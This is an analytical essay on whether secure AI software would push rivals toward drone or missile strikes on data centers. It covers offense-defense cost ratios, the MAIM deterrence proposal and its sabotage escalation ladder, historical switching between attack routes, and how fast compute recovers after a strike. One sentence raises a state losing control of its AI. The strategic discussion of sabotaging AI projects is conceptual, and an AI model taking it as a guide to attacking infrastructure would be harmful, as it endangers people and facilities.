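# Physical attacks on data centers, power and networks when software cannot be hacked

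## What an AI system needs in the physical world and what secure software leaves exposed

People reach AI models through phones, browsers and company networks, but the models run in data centers, large buildings full of specialized computers. An enemy can harm an AI system by hacking its software remotely or by kinetic attack, which uses physical force, such as launching a drone or missile, setting a fire or cutting a cable. Data centers in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia all came under kinetic attack in 2026.

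Two hostile governments might each depend on an advanced AI system whose software the other cannot hack. Each system would still occupy a limited number of buildings, which an attacker could wreck however good the software is. This exposure might return the advantage to the attacker. The defender might then remove that advantage through dispersal, which means spreading computing, data and power over many separate sites, or through hardening, which means making a site harder to damage with burial, stronger construction, spare systems or air defense. Whether the attacker keeps the advantage depends largely on what an AI system needs to keep working.

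### The physical chain behind a model

A trained model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers that anyone who has them can copy like any other file. But compute, meaning the chips and their processing capacity, exists only where the chips are. Most of the compute for the largest models is in AI data centers. The research group Epoch AI defines an AI data center as a building or a cluster of neighboring buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, with a shared owner or operator and hardware specialized for AI.

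The chips both train models and run them. Training sets a model's weights, and it typically spreads a single computation over many thousands of chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results for weeks or months. Running a model means using the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task. One copy needs only a small group of chips, and a data center runs many copies side by side. Running models used to take less computing power than training, but the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now improve results by letting models use more computing power on intermediate steps before they answer.

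Chip failures therefore affect training and running a finished model differently. When some of the chips in a training run fail, the whole run usually stops because the other chips are waiting for results that never arrive. Engineers save the half-trained weights at intervals so that they can restart from the latest save on the remaining chips. They lose the work done since that save, and the run is slower afterwards. When chips running a finished model fail, the copies of the model on those chips are lost, but the other copies keep running. Users notice slower or reduced service.

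All the chips depend on the building's racks, wiring and pipes, so damage to the building can idle chips that are themselves intact. Electricity is the most immediate need, because without it all computation stops except what batteries and generators can power. Cooling is nearly as urgent, since chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and without cooling they slow down and then shut off to prevent damage. If power or cooling fails, the hardware may survive unharmed. Training can then resume from its last save once the supply returns, but users who need answers during the outage won't get them.

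Training cannot continue without the fiber links that carry traffic between chips inside a data center. Other links connect the site to the outside and carry users' requests and the replies. If those outside links are cut, the data center can in principle keep training, provided that the data is already on site and the run does not span several sites, but remote users lose access to its models at once. A shortage of replacement parts takes the longest to have an effect. Chips and power equipment fail in ordinary use, so a site without new parts loses capacity over months, and a damaged site recovers only as fast as somebody can deliver and install what it lost.

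Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, ranks the New Carlisle site of Anthropic and Amazon first, with computing hardware that can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW). Colossus 2 follows at about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The data center figures exclude cooling and other overheads. Epoch's default allowance for companies such as Amazon adds about a fifth, which would bring New Carlisle to roughly 1,240 MW at peak. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW of computing hardware in 2028. Epoch bases its data center estimates on satellite images, permits and company documents, and expects about 80% of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

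Developers concentrate computing capacity because having more of it on one site makes it easier to train more capable models. The record for the largest site by computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Such sites cost tens of billions of dollars to build, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to its *AI data centers*. That is a rough first estimate of how long it would take to replace a destroyed site from nothing, in peacetime and with every supplier intact. But a data center can run many jobs for many customers at once, and a developer can keep its models in several places, so one site is not the same as one AI system.

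### What "impregnable software" would mean

Formal verification is the best available route to software that nobody can break into. Engineers write an exact specification of what the program may do and a mathematical model of the machine that runs it. A mathematical proof then shows that every run of the program on that model meets the specification, including runs on inputs devised by an attacker. A separate program, the proof checker, verifies each step. Testing is weaker because a clean result means only that nobody has found a fault yet.

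Formal verification was rare for decades because it took so much work. Its best-known success is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart). Verifying its 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Kleppmann (2025) cited these figures in *Prediction* and forecast that AI would make verification common. He argued that language models suit the job because their mistakes do no harm, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again.

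The forecast has held up well. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) report verifying xv6, a small operating system kernel of 6,657 lines, with the help of AI agents in 102 days, including the time to build their proof framework. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) proved key security properties of the code behind the messaging service Signal. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but people have to trust only about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description.

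None of these results makes software "impregnable". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic's guarantees apply only to 239 test entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes and a modeled computer. Anthropic acknowledged that most people run those libraries on processors other than the modeled one. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) describes a proof for the x86 processors common in servers, but so far it covers only the complete run of one small program.

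A data center runs firmware, operating systems with tens of millions of lines of code, network equipment and the software that trains and serves models. To make all of it unhackable, engineers would need a proof for every program that an outsider's input can reach. They would also need specifications that rule out everything the owner would consider a break-in, and the seL4 project warns that a proof establishes exactly what people specified, which may not be what they meant. An employee who misuses a valid password may not violate any specification. Two rivals with unhackable systems are therefore still hypothetical, though much more plausible than in 2024.

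Even if engineers do all this, every one of the proofs still concerns a program on a working machine. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the hardware must work correctly, be free of tampering, and stay within its operating conditions. A cosmic ray that changes a single bit in memory is enough to void the guarantee. Leip's result likewise holds only for one specific processor and only if nothing outside the process interferes with it.

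Kaashoek and Zeldovich went further than most by including power failures in their model. When the power goes off, every processor core halts. When it comes back on, the machine starts with fresh memory and an unchanged disk, and they proved that xv6 then continues to work correctly. But their model assumes that the disk always survives. Their main theorem is also a safety property, which limits the outputs the system may produce but doesn't require it to produce any, so a computer that never starts again satisfies the theorem. They have not yet proved a liveness property, which would guarantee that the program keeps making progress, and even that guarantee would hold only for a machine with power and intact parts.

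### Secrets read, computation altered, service stopped

An attacker may want to read an AI system's secrets, alter its computation or stop its service. Reading secrets would mean copying the weights or the work the model does for its users. Altering a computation could mean corrupting a training run or changing the model's answers. Stopping the service halts training and prevents anyone from using the model.

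Software proofs deal with the first two harms. The seL4 kernel has a proof of integrity (data cannot change without permission) and a proof of confidentiality (a program cannot learn information without permission). Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the seL4 proofs, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit ARM processors in August. The confidentiality proof covers only the channels in the hardware model, which does not include timing, so a program can sometimes still infer a secret from how long another program takes.

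Proofs about software can rule out crashes caused by malicious messages, which is very useful, but they cannot prevent the third harm, such as a fire that destroys a server.

Force can also bring back the first two harms. Anyone who seizes the machines, or tampers with them before or after installation, breaks the condition the proofs depend on, so secrecy and correct computation are no longer guaranteed. Encryption reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, because the keys must also be stored in hardware. Seizure and tampering require access to the equipment, however, which a weapon launched from far away does not provide. A missile strike gives the attacker neither a copy of the weights nor control over what the model does. The owner loses compute and time, but still has the model if another copy of the weights exists elsewhere.

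### Offense, defense and deterrence

International relations scholars use the concept of the offense-defense balance to judge whether attacking is worthwhile. Robert Jervis introduced it in 1978. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon, 1997) summarizes his argument that rivalry between states tends to become fiercer when technology, geography or politics makes attack cheaper and more effective. Critics objected that nobody could define the balance exactly or measure it. In response, *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defined it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

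For data centers, "take territory" has to be replaced with something like "put the site out of service for a given time". Suppose a government spends $100 million on protecting a site. If an attacker needs $300 million of weapons to disable it for six months, the ratio is 3 and the balance favors defense. If $20 million is enough, the ratio is 0.2 and the balance favors offense. If the ratio stays at 0.2 as both sides spend more, the attacker can cancel each further $10 million of protection with $2 million of weapons, and the defender cannot win by spending alone. The ratio also depends on the length of the outage, since disabling the site for a single day would presumably cost less.

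If software were perfect, the ratio for hacking would be infinite, because no amount of money would buy a way in. The ratio for physical attack would still be finite, and the software would not determine whether it was above or below 1.

A cost ratio is only one way to describe the offense-defense balance. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that writers also use the term for the amount of damage, the power to coerce and the stability of peace, and he doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable. He also cites the old rule of thumb that an invading army must be three times the size of the defending one, but adds that attackers do not always need that many soldiers. The cost ratio also leaves out the target's value. An attacker might spend $300 million to disable a site that cost $20 billion, even if the ratio favors the defender.

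The ratio also leaves out what happens to the attacker afterwards. Strategists distinguish between denial and punishment. Denial means stopping an attack by making it fail, such as by shooting down the drones or having so much spare capacity elsewhere that a hit changes little. The term also covers stopping a rival's AI project by wrecking it. Punishment means deterring an attack by threatening retaliation, and it can protect even a building with no defenses if the enemy believes the threat. Some proposals use both, including Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

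## The view that physical exposure gives the advantage back to the attacker

The MAIM proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which argues that a state can usually stop a rival's AI project if it fears the project enough. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. Six months after that paper, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replied to its critics.

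The war in Ukraine led other writers to a similar view. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026) that the strikes had revealed a basic weakness in AI worldwide. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (2026), O'Brien expects armed forces to treat data centers as effective and legitimate targets from now on, and expects attacks on them even in conflicts short of war.

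None of these writers assumed software that nobody can hack. Applied to that case, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI sites are large, fixed, easy to see, expensive and slow to replace.
2. Weapons that can reach them are cheap by comparison.
3. An attacker who finds one route closed takes the cheapest route still open.
4. So securing the software moves the attack to the buildings and does not end it.

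### Big, immobile targets and cheap weapons

Most of the detail about AI sites comes from Martin. Ordinary data centers have averaged about 100,000 square feet, while the Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates was originally planned to cover ten square miles. Most data centers are above ground and hard to hide. Unlike the American B-1 bombers that left Britain that same month, they cannot be moved when danger approaches. Martin adds that the systems inside a data center are tightly integrated, which makes the whole site more vulnerable.

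How long a site takes to replace depends on its owner's access to suppliers. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) quotes computing specialists who thought that cleaning the equipment could take months and replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years. But Russia has trouble buying those chips. A country with normal access to suppliers should recover faster, though even in peacetime the largest sites take more than a year to build.

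The premise that cheap weapons can damage far more expensive targets seems obvious when a site costs $20 billion. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) gives an extreme example. The 1993 World Trade Center bomb cost about $400 and did $550 million of damage. Sandler explains that a defender has to protect every possible target, while an attacker can concentrate on a single weak one.

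However, the offense-defense balance depends on the cost of getting past the defenses, not just on the weapon's price and the target's value. If a drone costs $50,000 and the defender shoots down 99 of every 100, each hit costs the attacker $5 million on average. That is still far less than the value of a $20 billion campus, but one hit will not destroy the whole campus, and the attacker may need hundreds.

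The premise about routes is also incomplete, because closing the digital route moves the attack only when the next cheapest route is still worth taking. Suppose a government values a six-month outage at a rival's data centers at $1 billion. Hacking would cost it $50 million and a physical strike $400 million, including the expected cost of any retaliation, so it will hack. If the rival makes its software unhackable, the government will switch to the strike, which still costs less than the outage is worth to it. But if the strike would cost $1.5 billion, the government will give up.

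Even then, attackers will switch to a physical attack only if it achieves the same goal. A missile cannot copy a model's weights, so the argument about switching applies only to attackers who want to stop the rival's work.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

MAIM concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a state to reach it through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They argue that the first state to succeed might develop weapons that overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and that its rivals could not rely on a promise never to use them. The state might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger its allies as well as its rivals.

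Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect states to sabotage any project that seems close to this point. They describe an escalation ladder, in which states turn to harsher measures when milder ones fail. Software that nobody can hack would remove some of its steps.

| Step | What the state does | What is left if nobody can hack the software |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what the rival is building and how far it has got | Informants and satellite images |
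| Covert sabotage | Quietly spoils the training so that the model turns out worse | Insiders with legitimate access |
| Open cyberattack | Visibly disrupts the data center or the services it relies on | Nothing, if those services are equally secure |
| Physical strike | Damages or destroys the site | Everything |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens or attacks things unrelated to the AI project | Nearly everything |

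The paper predicts that milder forms of sabotage will work, so it presents physical strikes as a late and probably unnecessary step. Several readers objected to this emphasis on hacking, including one who commented on Hendrycks's *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), a post that introduced the paper. That reader argued that cyberattacks cannot reliably disable anything for longer than days or weeks. If that is right, deterrence already depends on the threat of physical force more than the paper suggests, and with perfect software it would depend on that threat almost entirely.

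Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default condition between AI powers because it needs no treaty. They argue that states already have the motive and the means to disable each other's projects, and only have to recognize this. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. They say that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, and that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are fragile enough that powerful states could block them for months or years. They also say that the data centers are too large and hot to bury easily.

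Unlike a nuclear power, which deters by threatening to retaliate after its enemy strikes, a state practicing MAIM would attack first, before its rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They argue that criticism based on the reliability of retaliation therefore does not apply to MAIM, although a state planning a strike would still have to consider how its victim might respond.

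The proposal also mixes a prediction with a recommendation, which Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* separates. The prediction is that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, because China would threaten or carry out sabotage and the United States would back down to avoid a world war. The recommendation is that people should welcome this situation and help both countries advance slowly and safely under the continuing threat. Someone can accept the prediction and reject the recommendation, and only the prediction bears on whether the attacker has the advantage. The advantage would be unusual because each state could stop the other from finishing but could not use that power to finish first, since its own project would be just as exposed.

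There is little sign of such sabotage so far. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter passed on an objection by the journalist Robert Wright: if the forecasts of AI progress are right, a rational adversary of the United States should already be sabotaging American projects. The strikes of 2026 do not meet this objection, because they took place in wars that had already begun, and Martin expects the Ukrainian ones to have minimal effect on the global AI race, since Russia is years behind the leaders. The same reader suggested that America's adversaries may hold back because they expect to gain more by spying. That would fit with the lax security that Hendrycks and Khoja describe, because a government that can copy a rival's work has less reason to destroy it.

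### Do attackers really switch routes?

The best-known evidence comes from airports. The United States began screening airline passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and other countries soon followed. Before then, hijackers worldwide had seized an average of more than 16 aircraft per quarter. According to Sandler, that number immediately fell by almost eleven and stayed down.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, asked what happened to other kinds of terrorism. They used quarterly counts of each type of international attack from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical model has an equation for each type, which predicts the number of attacks each quarter from the recent numbers of all the types. The model also includes a term that switches on when a policy begins, to estimate how much each type rose or fell as a result. They could therefore look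 for shifts from one type of attack to another, which a count of hijackings alone would miss.

They found that terrorists often shifted to other kinds of attack. According to the estimates in Sandler's later summary, there were 14 fewer hijackings per quarter after metal detectors were introduced, but almost 12 more hostage-takings away from aircraft and 7 more assassinations, so the increases together exceeded the decrease. Similarly, after the United States fortified its missions in 1976, attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight per quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and soldiers outside the walls increased. Enders told Bocchino, in *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, that terrorists "look for the weakest link" and that defensive policies do little to stop them.

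The evidence as a whole is weaker than that remark suggests. The US Justice Department's website CrimeSolutions summarizes a 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley that combined five studies of airport security. The review found about 6 fewer hijackings per period and about 7 more attacks of other kinds, with no statistically significant change in the total. Other attacks could have fully replaced the prevented hijackings, but the total could also have risen or fallen modestly, by too little to detect in the data. Four of the five studies used data from the same years, 1968 to 1988, so they aren't independent confirmations. If the data begin in January 1968, they also cover only 20 quarters before metal detectors were introduced.

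Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, found that metal detectors and police at checkpoints made new hijacking attempts less likely, but that other factors mattered too. Fewer hijackers headed for Cuba once it made hijacking a crime, and successful hijackings encouraged more. Enders and Sandler found that some types of attack rise and fall together, and that metal detectors reduced incidents involving diplomats as well as hijackings, so blocking one type of attack does not always push attackers to another.

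The comparison with AI works best where two kinds of attack serve the same purpose. A terrorist group that wants publicity can get it from a hijacking or a kidnapping, and a government that wants to stop a training run could use a cyberattack or a missile. But governments will probably switch methods less readily than terrorists did, because a government that moves from hacking to bombing may start a war, while a terrorist group is already outlawed and loses little by switching.

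Cryptocurrency is a comparable case with stronger digital security. Its owners control their money with a private key, a secret number that thieves cannot realistically guess or calculate, but thieves can threaten the owner. People in the field call this a "wrench attack", after a cartoon in which a cheap wrench defeats strong encryption. *The Rise of Crypto Wrench Attacks*, by the trade body CryptoUK, explains that hacking takes time and specialist skill, while intimidation is cheap and works immediately. As an example of how criminals' methods have changed, it describes one group that began with online fraud and taking over victims' phone numbers.

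Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues (2024) published the first comprehensive study of these attacks, *Investigating Wrench Attacks*, using sources that included 10 interviews with victims and experts and 146 news articles. In *$5 Wrench Attacks*, a July 2025 post on the blog Bentham's Gaze, they warned that the attacks had increased rapidly worldwide since the study appeared. Also that year, kidnappers in France abducted the co-founder of a major maker of hardware wallets, devices for keeping keys safe from hackers, along with his partner. They demanded a ransom in cryptocurrency before police freed the couple. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) classes such cases as failures of human and physical security, while the rest of the cases it covers are software incidents.

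These cases show that strong encryption does not protect its owner from force, but they are poor evidence that encryption caused the violence. The price of bitcoin rose steeply between the study and the warning, which gave robbers more to steal regardless of digital security. A quarter of the attacks in the study happened when people met to trade in person, and many of those may have been ordinary robberies. The researchers also had no count of the hacks that criminals abandoned, so they could not measure switching as Enders and Sandler did.

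A larger difference is that a government that bombs a data center gets no copy of the model, whereas a robber who gets the key gets the money. The closer parallel in AI would be coercing an employee who has access to the weights. Owners would have to block this physical route to theft with rules about who can do what, since software proofs and air defenses would not help.

Iran's nuclear program is probably a better comparison than either, because the attackers were governments that wanted to stop a technical project. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and American aircraft bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, so states did use both cyber and physical attacks against the same program. But the attacks were 15 years apart, and Iran had far more enriched uranium by the second, so nobody can tell whether better computer security led to the bombing.

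The data center strikes of 2026 also leave open whether attackers would switch to physical attacks if software could not be hacked. Martin describes the Ukrainian drone attack on Yandex as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's own data centers. Unhackable software was not the reason for it. The attack shows that a government may choose force while hacking is still possible, which supports the claim that physical attack is attractive but is not evidence that attackers would switch.

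### Does securing software invite force?

The escalation ladder also suggests that better digital security could make the use of force more likely. It would remove the milder ways of stopping a project, leaving a worried rival to choose between bombing it and accepting it. It would also keep the rival's spies from learning whether the project is dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this argument when they discuss countries with weak AI programs. They suggest that Russia, for example, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They advise states not to harden AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation, and they warn that a secretive and heavily hardened race would invite panic. In his own post, Hendrycks recommends that companies concentrate on keeping out terrorists and disloyal insiders. He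 considers security against superpowers much harder and arguably much less important.

One half of the claim is stronger than the other. Suppose a government believes a rival's project has a one-in-five chance of soon giving the rival dominance. It rates the harm to itself from that outcome at 100 units, from carrying out a physical strike at 10, and from carrying out covert digital sabotage at 1.

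Removing the milder options can only make force more likely. If the government's spies can tell exactly which projects are dangerous, the government will covertly sabotage those and leave the others alone. If covert sabotage becomes impossible, it will bomb the dangerous ones, since it loses 10 units by bombing a dangerous project and 100 by leaving it alone. The chance of a strike then rises from zero to one in five.

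Secrecy can lead to more strikes or fewer, depending on whether the government expects to lose more by doing nothing or by striking. Suppose one project in five is dangerous and would cause a loss of 100 units. With good information, the government would strike only the dangerous projects. Without it, the government expects to lose 20 units by leaving any given project alone. If a strike means a loss of 10 units, it will strike every project, even though four out of five are harmless. If a strike means a loss of 30 units, it will never strike.

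An owner can also secure its software and still give rivals some information about its project. Hendrycks suggests that states could demand inspections of each other's projects. In one version, an AI system would examine the code and report only whether the project complies with an agreement, so that the inspectors learn no other secrets. Inspections could replace some of the information that spies used to provide. But they would not make quiet sabotage possible again, so a government that discovered a violation could respond only with diplomacy, economic pressure or force.

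The claim also assumes that rivals will act on their fears. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it yet, because no government has faced a project that it could neither hack nor spy on. The claim is not a good reason to leave software insecure either, because criminals and terrorists, whom Hendrycks himself wants to keep out, could exploit the same weaknesses.

### What a successful strike requires

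For physical exposure to give the attacker an advantage, strikes must first be feasible. Weapons have to get past the defenses and hit enough of the right sites, including any spare ones that could take over the work. Martin's point about size and fixed locations supports feasibility, but it applies to each site separately. A state with one enormous campus is much more exposed than one with the same number of chips spread across fifty sites.

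The effects also have to last, and how long depends on what the attacker wants. An army that wants to disrupt its enemy's communications during an offensive may need only a few days. A government that wants to keep a rival from being the first to reach superintelligence needs an outage long enough to catch up or force an agreement, and it may have to strike again whenever the rival rebuilds.

The result also has to justify the weapons used, any lost aircraft or crews, the damage to relations with other countries, and whatever the victim does in return. An attacker has to consider these conditions together, because a larger strike should keep the rival's systems out of service for longer but uses more weapons, probably kills more people and gives the victim more reason to hit back. Hendrycks and colleagues propose building AI data centers far from cities, which would reduce the number of deaths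 but also make a strike easier for a government to order.

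## The view that destruction only delays a rival

Destroying a rival's data centers delays it only until it has enough computing capacity to carry on. Some writers expect the rival to recover soon. They accept that the buildings are exposed but argue that an AI project can survive losing them. Its owner can keep copies of the weights elsewhere, the surviving chips can do the most important work, factories go on making more, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with fewer chips.

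*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but warns that eliminating a rival's AI program might not be feasible. In a 2026 computer simulation, no attack on compute in the last year before superintelligence set the defender back by more than three years in any scenario.

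### What survives a strike

After a strike, a developer with a spare copy of its weights may have too few chips left to run the model for all its users. But it can keep improving the model on the remaining chips and use it to help with the research.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers an arrangement in which countries would destroy the data centers of any country that broke an agreement to restrain AI development. If the others took days to notice a violation, the violator could copy out its model weights and algorithmic insights just before it lost its data centers. It would then begin the race to rebuild with a decisive head start.

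Knowledge is also hard to destroy. The Modern War Institute at West Point contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose essential material governments can intercept. AI chips are sold commercially and are already spread around the world, and American export controls have proved porous. AI companies also publish detailed technical reports and training methods, so ideas spread unusually easily. A developer recovering from a strike hardly needs those reports, since its own staff already know how they built the last model.

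### How quickly the chips come back

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a country's total capacity grows at that pace, about five-sixths of the chips it will have in two years do not exist yet, so an attacker cannot destroy them today.

A short calculation shows what this does to the damage. Suppose a country has capacity S₀ when the attacker strikes, and that its capacity would otherwise grow at a steady rate g. The strike destroys a fraction f of the existing chips, but new ones arrive exactly as they would have without it. After a time t, the country's capacity is

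S(t) = S₀(e^(gt) − f)

The first term is the growth the country would have had anyway, and the second is the loss, which stays constant as capacity grows. With capacity doubling every nine months, g is ln 2 / 9, or about 0.077 per month. If the strike destroys 90% of the chips, f is 0.9, and capacity returns to its old level when e^(gt) reaches 1.9, after about 8.3 months.

By then the country would have had almost twice as much, so it is still behind where it would have been. Its lag, L, is the time since its original path passed through the capacity it has now:

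L(t) = −(1/g) ln(1 − f e^(−gt))

With a starting capacity of 100 units, the formulas give these results:

| Months after the strike | Capacity without the strike | Capacity after losing 90% | Lag behind the original path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 30 months |
| 8.3 | 190 | 100 | 8.3 months |
| 12 | 252 | 162 | 5.7 months |
| 24 | 635 | 545 | 2 months |

A strike that destroyed half the chips would initially cause a nine-month lag, and capacity would return to its old level in about five months.

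Losing 90% is a severe assumption. By September 2026, Epoch AI had mapped 86 AI data center sites worldwide, which together held an estimated 44% of global AI compute. The rest is at sites its database does not yet cover, many of them presumably smaller.

The growth rate is less certain than the algebra because Epoch AI's figure is for growth in new capacity, whereas the formula requires growth in total capacity. The two rates are equal only if additions have grown at the same rate for a long time, and in 2023 they grew about sixfold. Total capacity is therefore probably still growing somewhat faster than the rate used in the formula, which would shorten the recovery. The figure is also worldwide, so a country that gets a shrinking share of new chips would recover more slowly.

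A bigger problem is that the formula treats each new chip as useful on the day it arrives. If the strike also destroyed the halls meant to house it, the chip will sit in a warehouse until another hall is ready. The strikes of 2026 provide some evidence on how long repairs take in practice.

### When new chips stop arriving

The calculation does not hold if the country also loses its chip supply, its funding or its power. In the worst case it adds no capacity and stays at 10 units, so the lag grows by a month every month. After a year the country would be 42 months behind its original path, compared with less than six in the table.

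The case for a quick recovery is weakest for chip factories. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that companies planning to expand their compute consistently name AI chip manufacturing as their main constraint. CNAS (2026) quotes the head of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the best chips, as saying that the bottleneck is TSMC's production, not electricity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a new chip factory typically takes three to five years to build. Such a factory also needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of these machines, according to *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026).

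The Modern War Institute is right that finished chips are spread all over the world, but the capacity to make the best ones is concentrated in a few places. A country that lost its main supplier would have to rely for years on the chips it already had and whatever older factories could produce.

The same concentration should make an attacker hesitate, because the attacker may depend on the same factories. China still relies heavily on imported or smuggled American-designed chips, many of which come from TSMC. Pham and Scholten suggest that shared dependence on such bottlenecks could help deter a war over Taiwan. Governments can also restrict a supply chain without force. According to an analysis in Lawfare, Beijing could look for ways to slow American AI if it believed the United States was close to a breakthrough, and China has already begun to act more aggressively against sensitive American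 supply chains.

Electricity is probably a smaller obstacle for a country as a whole. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, energy shortages are unlikely to stop the growth of AI computing before the end of the decade. Getting power can be a larger obstacle for individual sites. Carnegie Endowment (2026) modeled data center finances and found that the time needed to get power affects returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do. A developer whose grid connection survived a strike would therefore have a considerable advantage over one that had to wait for a new one.

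### Pooling the surviving chips

Only a minority of a country's AI chips are used to develop its most advanced model. The rest serve customers, run other companies' software or belong to competing developers. After a strike, a government could take over the surviving chips and give them to its leading project.

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its leading developer owns 20 of them. A strike destroys 90% of the chips, with losses spread evenly across owners, which leaves the country with 10 units and the developer with 2. If the government then gives the developer nine-tenths of the surviving compute, the developer has 9 units, which is less than half of what it started with but much more than 2.

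The developer can also stop serving customers and use those chips for research. If 37% of its 20 units were serving customers before the strike, 12.6 were available for research. If it now devotes all 9 pooled units to research, its research compute has fallen by less than a third, although the country has lost 90% of its chips.

The result depends heavily on how much the leading developer owned before the strike. One estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is that a single AI company owns between 10% and 40% of the world's data center AI chips at any time. If shares within one country are similar, a developer with 10 units and the same mix of work had 6.3 units for research before the strike and would have more for research afterwards. A developer with 40 units had about 25 for research and would lose nearly two-thirds of them.

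Pooling should be easier where few companies own the chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held about 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, so the US government would need to deal with only a few owners. But those companies rent much of this compute to others, and their customers would lose services they depend on while the country was under attack. The surviving chips would also be of different types and in different places, making them harder to use for a single training run.

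A country may pool its chips before anyone attacks. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will gather its compute into clusters of 100,000 chips or more, so that at least one Chinese laboratory can nearly match the American ones. China would then gain less from pooling chips after a strike, since the leading laboratory would already have most of the useful chips and would lose them along with everyone else's.

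### Doing more with fewer chips

Developers also keep finding algorithms that reach the same results with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the computation needed for a given result falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer that lost nine-tenths of its compute could match its earlier performance after about 15 months, even without new chips. If new chips also arrived as in the calculation above, it would need four and a half months.

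*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) assumes slower progress. It says the size of chip cluster that inspectors would have to monitor shrinks about threefold a year as algorithms improve. At that rate, offsetting the same tenfold loss would take about 25 months. The paper proposes a treaty, but its reasoning applies equally to bombing. If only hardware is limited, AI can still improve through better algorithms, and ordinary consumer computers might eventually be enough to build something dangerous.

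Research would probably slow after the strike, but these figures are calculated as if it continued at the same pace. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which need chips. AI systems also need chips to run on as they take over more of the research. If the loss of compute cut the pace of algorithmic progress to a third, offsetting the damage would take 46 months instead of the 15 calculated at the sixfold rate.

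Another model of AI development estimates the slowdown if a developer permanently lost 90% of its research compute. In the model, the final stretch of progress toward superintelligence takes about six times as long, with an 80% chance that the true factor lies between 3.5 and 8. Progress first drops to a tenth of its former speed, then partly recovers as better algorithms make each remaining chip more useful. Such a slowdown would be very serious if it lasted, but a developer that regained its old capacity within eight months would be slowed only briefly.

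Better algorithms also help every developer. By the time an attacked developer matches its old performance after 15 months, a rival that nobody attacked has had the same 15 months to improve.

For this reason the 30-month lag in the table, which counts only chips, overstates how far the country's AI would fall behind. If hardware grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, the two together grow about fifteenfold, and a tenfold loss of compute equals about 10 months of combined progress. With threefold algorithmic progress, it equals about 14 months. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly estimates that America's tenfold compute advantage over China amounts to a lead of one to two years.

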